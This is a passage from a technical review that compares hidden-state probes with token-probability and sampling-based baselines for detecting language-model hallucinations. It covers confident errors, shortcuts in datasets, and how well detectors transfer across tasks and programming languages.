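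Someone with the catalogue could look up the identifier and would not need a detector. A list that complete seldom exists for checking invented journal articles, and a particular invention may appear only once.

Li, Ma and Wang could not run their planned test, in which training and test answers would share no identifiers, because 99% of the answers formed one connected group when linked by shared prompts or identifiers. In a weaker version, they divided the identifiers into five blocks, used each block in turn as the test set and judged answers only on the identifiers in that block. The baseline's AUC fell to 0.8094, and the gain from adding hidden states rose to 0.0285 (0.0142 to 0.0434), which is 15% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUC of 1. This fits the idea that the first gain was small because of the ceiling rather than a lack of signal. But the baseline narrowly failed its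 comparison with the generation signals alone, so the gain may be overstated, and Li, Ma and Wang do not accept it as an estimate for unseen identifiers.

A numerical fault also affected Qwen's token scores on identifiers. In almost every answer, some log-probabilities were not finite, and the original analysis dropped them. After a repair, the gain was still very small, at 0.0028. The fault also prevented a planned breakdown of the gain by token confidence, which could have shown whether the hidden states help most with confident errors.

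Both models are small, and neither task involves long prose, where harmless variation in wording makes token scores less informative. Hidden states might add more there. If they removed the same 14% to 24% of ranking mistakes from a trained long-answer baseline with an AUC of 0.80, the AUC would rise by 0.03 to 0.05, but nobody has measured this gain.

### Question difficulty in a looped model

A baseline can also leave out simple facts about the question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tried to predict whether a model would answer logic questions correctly. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The probe reads the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only answers in which the model has not stated a conclusion by that point.

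On the first set of 599 questions, token log-probabilities had an AUC of 0.515 and the hidden-state probe had an AUC of 0.758. Kirin reports the difference, 0.243, as the gain from adding hidden states. The combined detector also had an AUC of 0.758, because it compressed the token scores together with the hidden states before classification, and the handful of scores had almost no influence on the compressed inputs alongside 24,576 activations.

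This mistake makes the test compare the probe with the baseline instead of measuring what hidden states add to the baseline. It had little effect here because the token scores performed close to chance, but it would hide a real gain over a strong baseline. If Li, Ma and Wang had made it on Qwen's identifiers, their combined detector would have scored about as well as the probe alone, and the measured gain would have been −0.045 instead of +0.0016. Kirin fixed the problem by compressing only the hidden states.

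Difficulty had a much larger effect. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, the gain over token log-probabilities alone was 0.153. Kirin then added six facts about each question to the baseline, including the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. This raised the baseline's AUC from 0.530 to 0.681, about the same as the probe's 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the expanded baseline, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The interval excluded zero in 16 of the 31 ways the questions were split into folds.

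This baseline is somewhat too strong because one of the six facts was the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question. Even so, most of the original advantage could have come from recognising hard questions.

Comparing two answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. In 73 held-out pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, against 52% for token log-probabilities combined with the question features. The hidden states therefore contain information that those scores lack. But a simple classifier on the words of the same 48 tokens was right 75% of the time, so the visible text contains an equally useful signal. Both may be detecting how soon the model states its answer. In most pairs it stated the wrong answer sooner, and in the other pairs the probe was right only 52% of the time.

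Kirin also tested a baseline that used the finished answers and the agreement among four samples. Adding the early probe to this baseline did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to accept. The baseline had an advantage because it used the complete answers, while the probe used only their first 48 tokens, but the probe can give an earlier warning. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) similarly found in head-to-head tests that output confidence detected hallucinations better than activation probes in every model above 410 million parameters, although a probe can flag a possible hallucination before the first token is generated.

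### Cues in the prompt

Probes that read the model's hidden state before it answers are especially likely to learn about the question instead of the answer. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that published detection scores reflect both kinds of information, and that cues from the question do not generalise to new domains. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) measured this problem on 784 factual questions, using models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. The study compared a probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token with four classifiers that received only information about the question: its words, features such as its length and the year it mentions, its subject area and, in the most generous version, an annotator's estimate of its difficulty.

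On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of these four. It led by 3.0 points on questions about events before the model's training cutoff and trailed by 2.5 points on obscure questions. The results varied by 3 to 6 points from fold to fold, so none of these differences is clear. The probe did 7.4 points better at predicting whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly. Kazei's explanation is that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so some layer has to encode that, whereas the truth of an answer also depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent.

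Llama 3.2 3B is a strong counter-example, since its probe beat the prompt features by 21 to 25 points on samples from two other sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. On PopQA, the margin was 4.4 points for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size does not explain the difference. Kazei points out that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had answered confidently and wrongly, which may have made the signal easier to read, though nobody has tested this.

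Prompt features contain no token scores, so these margins don't measure what the probe adds to an output-side baseline. The model computes its first answer token from the same position that the probe reads, so that token's probabilities may account for some of Llama's 25-point margin. On multiple-choice questions, Li, Ma and Wang found that a gain of 0.22 or more over text alone fell to 0.06 or less once the baseline included generation signals.

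### Cues in the dataset

Some test sets supply the answers instead of having the model write them, and the wrong answers can differ from the right ones in style. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, mostly with Llama-3.3-70B. On HaluEval, whose answers came from ChatGPT, a control based on text similarity reached an AUC of 0.98 without using the model. The paper's own probe, which uses differences between upper layers, scored 0.96 on the supplied answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own. High scores on HaluEval's supplied answers are therefore poor evidence that a probe detects hallucinations.

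The control uses the reference answer, which no detector would have in practice. Its published formula also compares the hallucinated answer with the reference no matter which answer is being judged, so it is unclear how the control can rank one answer above the other.

The comparison on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, is more useful because Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained both the probes and an output-side detector on labelled answers. The mean log-probability of an answer, which requires no training, had an AUC of 0.56. A classifier trained on statistics of the log-probabilities, such as their minimum and variance, reached 0.76, and the best probes reached 0.91. Training an output-side detector on labels therefore closes 0.20 of the 0.35 gap between the untrained score and the best probes, leaving 0.15.

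Vathul and colleagues found no such difference on one-sentence answers from the same kind of training data, but their output-side detector processed entropies in order, while the one in this study used only a few summary numbers. A better classifier on token scores might close some of the remaining 0.15 gap. A classifier that reads the text might also help, because the similarity control scores 0.77 on HaluBench, although the paper elsewhere describes that control as no better than chance there. All 12 models in the study also seem to have been tested on the same 500 labelled answers. If so, the token scores mostly measure how improbable an answer is under a model that didn't write it.

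On RAGTruth, the source-based dataset that Itkin used, the same types of probe scored 0.46 to 0.47, no better than guessing. The paper reports that every method there scored between 0.43 and 0.57, although its table includes values of 0.39 and 0.78. The two datasets have the same number of labelled answers, so a shortage of training data alone cannot explain why the probes work on one but not the other.

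Hussain and Kantarcioglu's trained classifier reached 0.76 on HaluBench from log-probabilities alone, which is evidence against their conclusion that detection has to use internal representations. They based that conclusion on correct and hallucinated answers having nearly the same average log-probability. They did not add the probe's score to the classifier, so the conditional gain could be smaller than 0.15 if a stronger baseline caught the same errors as the probe, or larger if the two detectors fail on different answers.

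## When the model is wrong with high token probability

A probe could help most with confident errors, where the model assigns nearly all its probability to a false detail. Entropy and surprisal are then as low as they are for a well-known fact, so no threshold on them can separate the error from the fact. An overall AUC doesn't isolate a probe's benefit on these errors, because it also includes many errors that token scores already detect.

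*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two people. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model may confidently state that he was born there. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston can only guess where she was born, and might say Portland. Adding true statements makes four cases.

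| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident** | "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu." Neither entropy nor a good probe should flag it. | "Barack Obama was born in Chicago." Token scores miss it. A probe might catch it, as might another model or a reference source. |
| **Unsure** | One of a novelist's eight real book titles. Entropy flags it wrongly, and a probe could clear it. | "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland." Entropy, repeated samples and a probe should all catch it. |

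A probe can therefore beat entropy by catching low-entropy errors, recognizing high-entropy details as true, or doing both. Suppose entropy is high for 20 of 30 fabricated entities and 30 of 70 true ones. A score that only separates high from low entropy has an AUC of 0.62. A probe that also ranks the high-entropy entities perfectly, but ranks the low-entropy ones at random, has an AUC of 0.76. That gain of 0.14 is about as large as the linear probe's lead on the 70B model's LongFact answers, but it comes entirely from better ranking of the high-entropy entities.

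Confident errors can arise in at least three ways:

- The later tokens of a fabricated span may be nearly certain only because the first one is already in the text.
- The model may have learned a false association so strongly that every sample repeats it.
- The model may answer wrongly under one prompt although it answers the same question correctly under another.

### Certainty after the first wrong token

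Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured how well token scores detect hallucinations at each position in a hallucinated span. They recomputed the logits for every token in RAGTruth answers by four models, then compared the hallucinated tokens at each position with all the tokens outside hallucinated spans. On the first token of a span, entropy and perplexity had AUCs close to 0.8 for all four models. On later tokens, the AUCs were only slightly above 0.5.

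The drop follows from how a model generates text. A model inventing an author's surname might begin with "Whit", to which it gave a probability of 0.1. Once "Whit" is in the text, the model may give "combe" a probability of 0.95 because of how surnames are spelled, whether or not anyone named Whitcombe wrote the article.

Most hallucinated tokens are later ones, because the median span in this data has six to eight tokens. If a seven-token span has an AUC of 0.8 on its first token and 0.52 on the other six, the AUC over all seven is

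$$\frac{0.8 + 6 \times 0.52}{7} = 0.56.$$

Itkin's AUC for entropy on RAGTruth words was similar, although it came from a different model's probabilities.

The span-max rule already corrects most of this problem. A probe that scores all seven tokens highly looks far better than entropy in a token-level test, but at the span level it may add nothing to the warning that entropy gives at the first token.

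The rule fails when the uncertain choice comes before the span. In an invented reference, the first author's name may be a guess, while the journal is nearly certain given the invented title. If the test treats the author and the journal as separate spans, the journal's highest surprisal is low even though the journal never published the article. A probe might still detect the error from the journal's hidden states, since these depend on the earlier tokens. But an output-side detector that reads the scores in order, as HALT does, can also use the uncertainty about the author.

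The AUC of 0.8 also overstates how well entropy separates fabricated details from true ones. The first token of a hallucinated span usually starts a new piece of information, while the comparison tokens include word endings, punctuation and other predictable tokens. The first token of a true name can be just as hard to predict. Snel and Oh found no such pattern in non-hallucinated text, but they grouped its tokens by distance from the start of the response, not from the start of each true detail. When Obeso and colleagues compared fabricated entities with true ones in long answers, entropy reached an AUC of only 0.71 to 0.74 on LongFact.

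Snel and Oh suggest that hidden states may give a more reliable signal, but they tested only scores derived from logits. The hallucinations in their data are departures from a supplied source, so the exact figures may not apply to names and dates that a model invents from memory.

### Errors repeated in every sample

The span-max rule doesn't help detect an error when the model is confident from the first token. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors. They generated an answer from the model's most probable tokens, then drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise.

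The experiments used four models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Each combination of model and question set had two datasets, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only inconsistent errors. Both also included correct answers. The two datasets had equal numbers of errors, so the probes had the same amount of training data. Each probe was a small neural network that read the hidden state at the answer's last token, from the layer that worked best on validation data. The table gives the range of AUCs over the eight combinations.

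| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Every detector does worse on self-consistent errors, and Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's hidden states may not be enough to detect them. But the probe's lead is also largest on these errors. On average, the probe trained on the same question set beats the best of the three untrained scores by 0.14 on self-consistent errors and by 0.03 on inconsistent ones. For the probe trained on the other question set, the average leads are 0.08 and almost zero. If these results carry over to other tasks, a probe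 adds considerably more where sampling fails than where it works.

Semantic entropy had almost no chance of succeeding, because the errors were selected for having no variation in meaning. This selection also creates a problem for the probes, because it applies only to the errors, and correct answers can still vary from sample to sample. Any answer that varies in the self-consistent dataset is therefore correct, so a trained probe can learn to treat signs of uncertainty as evidence of truth, although in ordinary use they are evidence of error.

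For Mistral on SciQ, semantic entropy has an AUC of 0.36, so reversing the score would give 0.64 without detecting whether answers are true. A reversed score may account for part of the probes' lead, but it cannot explain all of their success. The probes reach at least 0.75 when trained on the same question set, and semantic entropy is closer to 0.5 in the other seven combinations of model and dataset. A fairer test would compare self-consistent errors only with self-consistent correct answers.

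Self-consistency is also an imperfect proxy for high token probability. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.94. There is then a 40% chance that all 15 samples give the wrong answer. Conversely, an answer that the model can phrase in many ways may have a low token probability even though every sample means the same thing.

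Another experiment suggests that much of the signal may not be specific to the model that wrote the answer. Tan and colleagues fed the finished answers to a second model and trained a probe on that model's hidden states. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, a probe on the model's own states had an AUC of 0.825. Probes on two smaller models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, both reached 0.81. With Llama 3.1 70B as the second model, the AUC was 0.874, and adding the 7B model's own states raised it only to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best combination did not use the 7B model's states.

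On this test, then, someone with only the question, the answer and a small open model could do nearly as well as someone with the original model's activations. A larger second model does better, perhaps because it knows facts that the first one gets wrong. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. These results are good evidence for using hidden states as a detector, but weak evidence that the model that made the error has private information about it.

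Self-consistent errors will probably make up a larger share of all errors as models grow. On SciQ, their number stayed level or rose slightly as Llama and Qwen models grew from a few billion parameters to 70 billion or more, while inconsistent errors became much rarer. Methods based on repeated samples would therefore miss a growing share of errors.

### Errors built on real associations

Cheang and colleagues suggest why such errors are hard to detect from hidden states. A model can use the association between Obama and Chicago to give a correct answer about his career or a wrong one about his birthplace. If the model retrieves "Chicago" in the same way both times, its internal states may be very similar.

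To test this, they put 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the next-token distribution shifted. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its shift was larger than the average for correct answers. They called the other errors, which depended less on the name, unassociated. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's.

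This procedure tends to select confident errors. If a model gives one name a probability of 0.9 and spreads its probability widely once the subject is hidden, the distribution changes a lot. If the distribution was already flat, hiding the subject cannot change it much. Cheang and colleagues found that associated hallucinations and correct answers both had low entropy, while unassociated hallucinations had much higher entropy.

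They trained probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each, over five random splits. They also drew five samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 and scored how well the samples agreed, using 200 questions from each category. The table gives the AUCs.

| Detector | Associated, Llama | Associated, Mistral | Unassociated, Llama | Unassociated, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
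| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token's state | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Answer probability is useless for detecting associated hallucinations, and the best probe is only moderately better. The probe's lead over answer probability is still larger here (0.20 and 0.17) than on unassociated hallucinations (0.07 and 0.03). The tests on self-consistent errors showed the same pattern. Measuring agreement among repeated samples closes most of this gap, leaving the probe ahead by 0.07 for Llama and 0.01 for Mistral.

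The hidden states of correct answers and associated hallucinations overlap. Cheang and colleagues compared the layer 25 states of answers within each category by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. It was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, and about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. They also computed the silhouette coefficient, which is near 0 for two overlapping groups and near 1 for two compact, well-separated groups. In both models, it was within 0.002 of zero for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and 0.33 to 0.40 for correct answers and unassociated hallucinations.

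They conclude from this that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. This fairly describes the largest differences between the states, but it does not rule out a smaller signal of truth, because a linear probe can use a direction that contributes very little to the overall distance between two groups. The probe does better than chance on Llama, with an AUC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72).

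But what it detects may be the selection rule. Every associated hallucination has a larger shift than the average correct answer. If half the correct answers fall below that average, a probe that recognised only whether the shift was above or below it would win all its comparisons with that half and tie with the rest:

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75.$$

This is higher than any probe in the experiment achieved. The probes could therefore be detecting only how strongly an answer depends on the subject, with no information about whether it is true. Applying the same cut-off to the correct answers would remove this shortcut.

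The best probe reads the last layer at the position where the model predicts its answer. A classifier given the full list of token probabilities could therefore match it, even though the probability of the chosen answer does not help.

Training the model to refuse doubtful questions had the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions that led to unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of such questions in a new sample. It also refused 28% of the questions that led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so its refusals did not separate these two groups. Fine-tuning on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate for questions that led to them only to 33%.

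Associated hallucinations are more common on well-known subjects. They made up about 1% of Llama's errors about the people with the least-viewed Wikipedia pages, and 29% of its errors about those with the most-viewed pages (14% of all answers about the latter were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated). Users probably ask about famous people more often than obscure ones, which would make these errors more common in use than in a random sample of facts. The labels in long-answer tests may let a probe score well by detecting obscurity, but such a probe would not help detect these errors.

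### Errors on facts the model can give correctly

A model that consistently says Obama was born in Chicago may never have learned the right answer. Models also make confident errors on questions they answer correctly when the prompt is slightly different. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly in all six attempts, each made after three solved examples. One attempt used the most probable token at each step, and the other five were sampled at a temperature of 0.5.

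The researchers then asked the known questions again with a new introduction and a single example. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a hard test, and Bob, the weaker student, only needs to pass. They kept the questions that the model now answered wrongly and measured its certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy.

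Answers above a threshold counted as certain. The threshold was the value that minimised the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of correct answers below it, in a sample with equal numbers of wrong and correct answers. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.

Errors described as "certain" vary widely in token probability. For Mistral 7B with the child's introduction, about 20% of errors exceeded the threshold of 0.5. At a probability of 0.55, the model has given 45% to other tokens, which most people wouldn't call certainty. The result for the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions is more striking, since about 20% of its errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2's errors were about as certain with 27 billion parameters as with nine billion, or slightly more so.

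These errors recur across introductions more often than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, Simhi and colleagues collected all the errors that had a high token probability with either introduction, and 27% of them occurred with both. Randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 4%.

Mistakes under the Bob prompt are weak evidence of error despite knowledge, because the model may be imitating a weak student. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) therefore added more natural requests and instructions to be accurate. Across all the prompts, three base models wrongly answered 4% to 6% of known TriviaQA questions and 7% to 14% of known questions from another dataset, Natural Questions. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the knowledge test, but answered the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously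 accurate.

*HACK* reports that high-certainty cases make up 9% to 43%, presumably of these errors on known facts. The earlier paper reports a similar range, and both ranges depend on the certainty threshold.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the last answer token's hidden state to separate errors on known facts from correct answers. Classifiers trained on one type of prompt performed within five percentage points of those trained on the type used for testing, so they had learned more than the wording of one prompt. But this test combined confident and unsure errors, and a classifier could do well by recognising the unsure ones. The researchers also built a probe specifically to detect and correct confident errors on known facts, which outperformed general-purpose methods by only 1% to 5%.

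Changing the hidden states can also correct some of these errors. Simhi and colleagues computed the average difference between the states of correct and wrong answers and added it to the model's activations while it was answering. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known TriviaQA facts, compared with 5% to 7% of errors on facts the model had never given correctly. Most errors remained, but the model could sometimes still produce the right answer, which is a reason to look for a detectable signal.

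Comparing the model's answers to different prompts can also catch these errors, because each one, by definition, has a second prompt that reliably produces the right answer. Further samples from the original prompt may repeat the mistake, but asking the question again in plain form would produce a conflicting answer. This method requires extra queries and a way to extract a clear question from the text, but no activations. A long answer with dozens of names and dates would require many extra queries, and a probe that worked equally well would use much less compute.

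*Inside-Out* (2025), by Gekhman and colleagues, studies hidden knowledge more directly by comparing internal scores for candidate answers with the probabilities the model assigns them. Simhi and colleagues cite it as evidence that correct knowledge can be read from a model's activations even when the generated answer is wrong. But comparing candidates is a different task from detecting errors, because a user checking a fabricated citation usually has only one answer and no alternatives.

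### Testing probes within a narrow band of token probability

Unlike the head-to-head tests on long answers, the studies of confident errors use short answers and select errors by self-consistency, dependence on the subject, or success under another prompt. A more direct test would measure the probe's AUC on only those entities in long answers for which the model gave every token a high probability. Token scores vary very little among such entities, so an AUC well above 0.5 would have to come from something other than those scores.

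Li, Ma and Wang planned a similar analysis for invented identifiers. They intended to group the answers by the log-probability of the identifier's tokens and measure the conditional gain in each group. But the numerical fault in Qwen's token scores affected these log-probabilities, and their plan required them to stop the analysis if that happened. They did not substitute the repaired scores, so the experiment gives no estimate of the gain. An exploratory analysis with the repaired scores could still be informative.

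For long answers, one could keep only the entities in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9 (a surprisal of at most 0.11). These should be the model's probabilities before any temperature adjustment, because the low temperature that Obeso and colleagues used for generation would raise many lower-probability tokens above 0.9. The correct entities must meet the same threshold as the fabricated ones, or the probe could exploit the same kind of shortcut as in the tests by Tan and colleagues and Cheang and colleagues. The comparison should also account for length, because every token has to qualify and long spans are therefore less likely to pass.

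Sample size would not be a serious obstacle. With 100 fabricated and 400 true entities in the band, an AUC near 0.70 would have a standard error of about 0.03, small enough to distinguish it clearly from chance.

Labelling is harder. If five of every 100 entities in the band were false, the automatic labels would correctly flag about four of them but would also flag about 15 of the 95 true ones, assuming the error rates that Obeso and colleagues measured on altered Wikipedia passages. Nearly four in five flagged entities would be true, and the test would mostly measure whether the probe could predict the annotator's mistakes. The problem is worse here than in the full dataset because confident errors are rarer. People would have to check the flagged entities by hand.

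Tests within the high-probability band should also compare the probe with two strong baselines. One is a classifier trained on the same spans with the text and complete token probabilities, and the other is a probe on a second model that reads the finished answer. If adding the original model's hidden states to each baseline improves detection, those states contain usable information about confident fabrications that the baselines miss. If the probe does no better than chance within the band, its lead over entropy on long answers must come from elsewhere, such as correctly accepting true details that the model was unsure about. A detector trained on the output might then learn to do the same.

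## Results across other tasks, datasets and models

A probe can learn any pattern that separates true from false in its labelled examples, including patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Entropy and surprisal aren't fitted to labels, so they can't pick up such patterns. Most of the probe results so far come from test data that resembled the training data. When the data change, probes tend to still outperform output scores on closely related material, but not on a different kind of task.

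### Seventeen datasets, each with its own training data

OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, covers 17 datasets, including trivia, summaries, mathematics, code and calls to software tools. The four main models have 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave each whole answer one label by comparing it with a reference, so the benchmark does not test whether a detector can find one false date in a mostly correct answer.

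The table gives AUCs averaged over the four models. The first column also averages over all five gray-box detectors, and the second over all eight white-box detectors. The last two columns show perplexity and a probe of Azaria and Mitchell's design, applied here to hidden states averaged over the answer's tokens.

| Scenario | Gray-box average | White-box average | Perplexity | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
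| Question answering (eight datasets) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Answers based on a supplied source | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Summaries | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Science problems | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Code | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Tool calls | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

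Over all datasets and models, gray-box detectors average 0.660 and white-box detectors 0.664. The white-box average is low partly because it includes methods that use no labels. One of them, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite values. Its average is at most about 0.60 on any model. The trained probe averages 0.755, compared with 0.682 for perplexity, and its lead ranges from 0.05 to 0.11 across models.

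Li and colleagues conclude that more access to the model raises the best achievable detection performance but doesn't guarantee robust gains. Their results for Llama-3.3-70B on seven of the datasets are consistent with this. The probe scores about 0.15 higher than perplexity on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but 0.13 lower on multiple-choice science questions.

None of the published AUCs is below 0.50, which suggests that Li and colleagues reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong way round. On a small test set, this can make a useless detector look mildly useful. HumanEval, one of the code datasets, has 164 problems, with about 33 left for testing. With so few answers, the AUC of a random score would differ from 0.5 by about 0.08 on average, so reversing the score whenever its AUC fell below 0.5 would raise the average AUC to 0.58. Reversing scores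 also brings the family averages closer together, because each family includes some weak detectors.

Li and colleagues also used 60% of each dataset for training, so the probes were trained on examples from every dataset they were tested on. The benchmark covers many tasks, but it does not show how a probe performs on a task it was not trained on.

The probe did worse than perplexity when it had few training examples. In a side experiment to measure the resources the detectors use, Li and colleagues applied them to at most 100 answers from each of four datasets, with about 60 for training and 20 for testing. The probe's average AUC was 0.58 and perplexity's was 0.77. On the full versions of these datasets, the same model's averages were 0.72 for the probe and 0.67 for perplexity. The small test sets make the first pair of figures rough, but a reversal this large suggests that the probe needs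 more than a few dozen labels.

### Transfer between kinds of question

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues tested probes on the dataset they were trained on and on others. They used ten datasets and four versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, small models from 2023 and 2024. The models wrote free-form responses, and a language model then located the answer tokens in each one, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

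The table shows three of the datasets, with each probe trained and tested on the same dataset. In WinoBias sentences, the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, sometimes against a gender stereotype. The output score is the lowest logit among the tokens considered.

| Dataset and model | Logits, whole response | Logits, answer tokens | Probe, answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
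| TriviaQA, Llama 3 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| WinoBias, Mistral | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| WinoBias, Llama 3 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Math, Mistral | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Math, Llama 3 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Comparing the probe with a score over the wrong tokens can inflate its lead considerably. On Mistral's trivia answers, the probe leads by 0.22 over the lowest logit in the whole response, but by only 0.10 over the lowest logit in the answer itself. On WinoBias, probes already reached 0.82 and 0.80 using the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had answered, so they could only have learned which questions the model tends to get wrong.

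When Orgad and colleagues tested the probes on other datasets, they kept working only where the new task called for similar skills, such as recalling facts. On tasks that called for different skills, such as judging the sentiment of a review, the probes were no better than uncertainty scores computed from the logits. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model has several distinct encodings of truth rather than a universal one. Another possible explanation is that the probes learned shortcuts. A probe that had partly learned to recognise hard trivia questions would also fail on film reviews, which are hard for different reasons.

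### A shortcut in RAGTruth

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, identified one such shortcut. RAGTruth's three tasks differ widely in how often models hallucinate. Llama 2 7B hallucinates in 86% of the business descriptions it writes from structured data, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its news summaries. Flagging every business description and nothing else gives an AUC of 0.712 without examining any answer. On the same data, Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored 0.704, a semantic entropy probe scored 0.714, and the best published method based on the model's internals scored 0.746.

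The business prompts contain JSON, which is easy to recognise from the activations. A linear probe on the last-layer state separated these prompts from the others perfectly. Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probes for detecting hallucinations reached an AUC of 0.80 on the combined data but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task, where the format no longer helps.

When detectors trained on RAGTruth were tested on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the linear probe's AUC fell to 0.51 and that of Azaria and Mitchell's detector to 0.55. Transfer between RAGTruth's own tasks was no better, with AUCs of 0.45 to 0.56 for the linear probe. But with the layer chosen for the combined data, that probe had reached only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task it was trained on, which is not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

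Methods without a trained classifier can also depend on a dataset. ReDeEP, the method that scored 0.746, combines attention to the source with a measure of how much the layers change the state, and its settings have to be tuned. On Dolly, another source-based dataset, its AUC with Llama 3 8B was 0.62 with settings tuned for Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned for RAGTruth.

These comparisons do not include entropy or surprisal. OpenHalDet gives a rough idea of how an output score might have done, because it includes both RAGTruth and a version of SQuAD. Perplexity scored 0.62 to 0.74 on RAGTruth and 0.61 to 0.76 on the SQuAD version. The models and labels differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but perplexity ranked answers better than chance on both datasets.

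### New programming languages and benchmarks

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), Campos, Klassert and Ulges tested an output score and a probe on the same data before and after a distribution shift. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs. Each model then read the problem and its own program, and answered Yes or No to whether the program was correct. The output score, called confidence, comes from the probability of that answer. The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state that produces the answer, trained on 512 positive and 512 negative examples.

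Campos and colleagues tried to predict whether a program passes its tests and whether the model's verdict on the program is right. They tested how well the probe transferred between LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries. They also tested transfer between Python, C++ and Java, keeping the test problems out of the training set. Each cell gives the AUC of confidence, then that of the probe.

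| Prediction and model | Within LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, Qwen | 0.815 / 0.844 | 0.650 / 0.656 | 0.815 / 0.697 | 0.759 / 0.878 | 0.755 / 0.790 |
| Program, gpt-oss | 0.723 / 0.793 | 0.648 / 0.575 | 0.721 / 0.690 | 0.696 / 0.859 | 0.691 / 0.693 |
| Verdict, Qwen | 0.672 / 0.699 | 0.552 / 0.480 | 0.669 / 0.516 | 0.644 / 0.761 | 0.643 / 0.668 |
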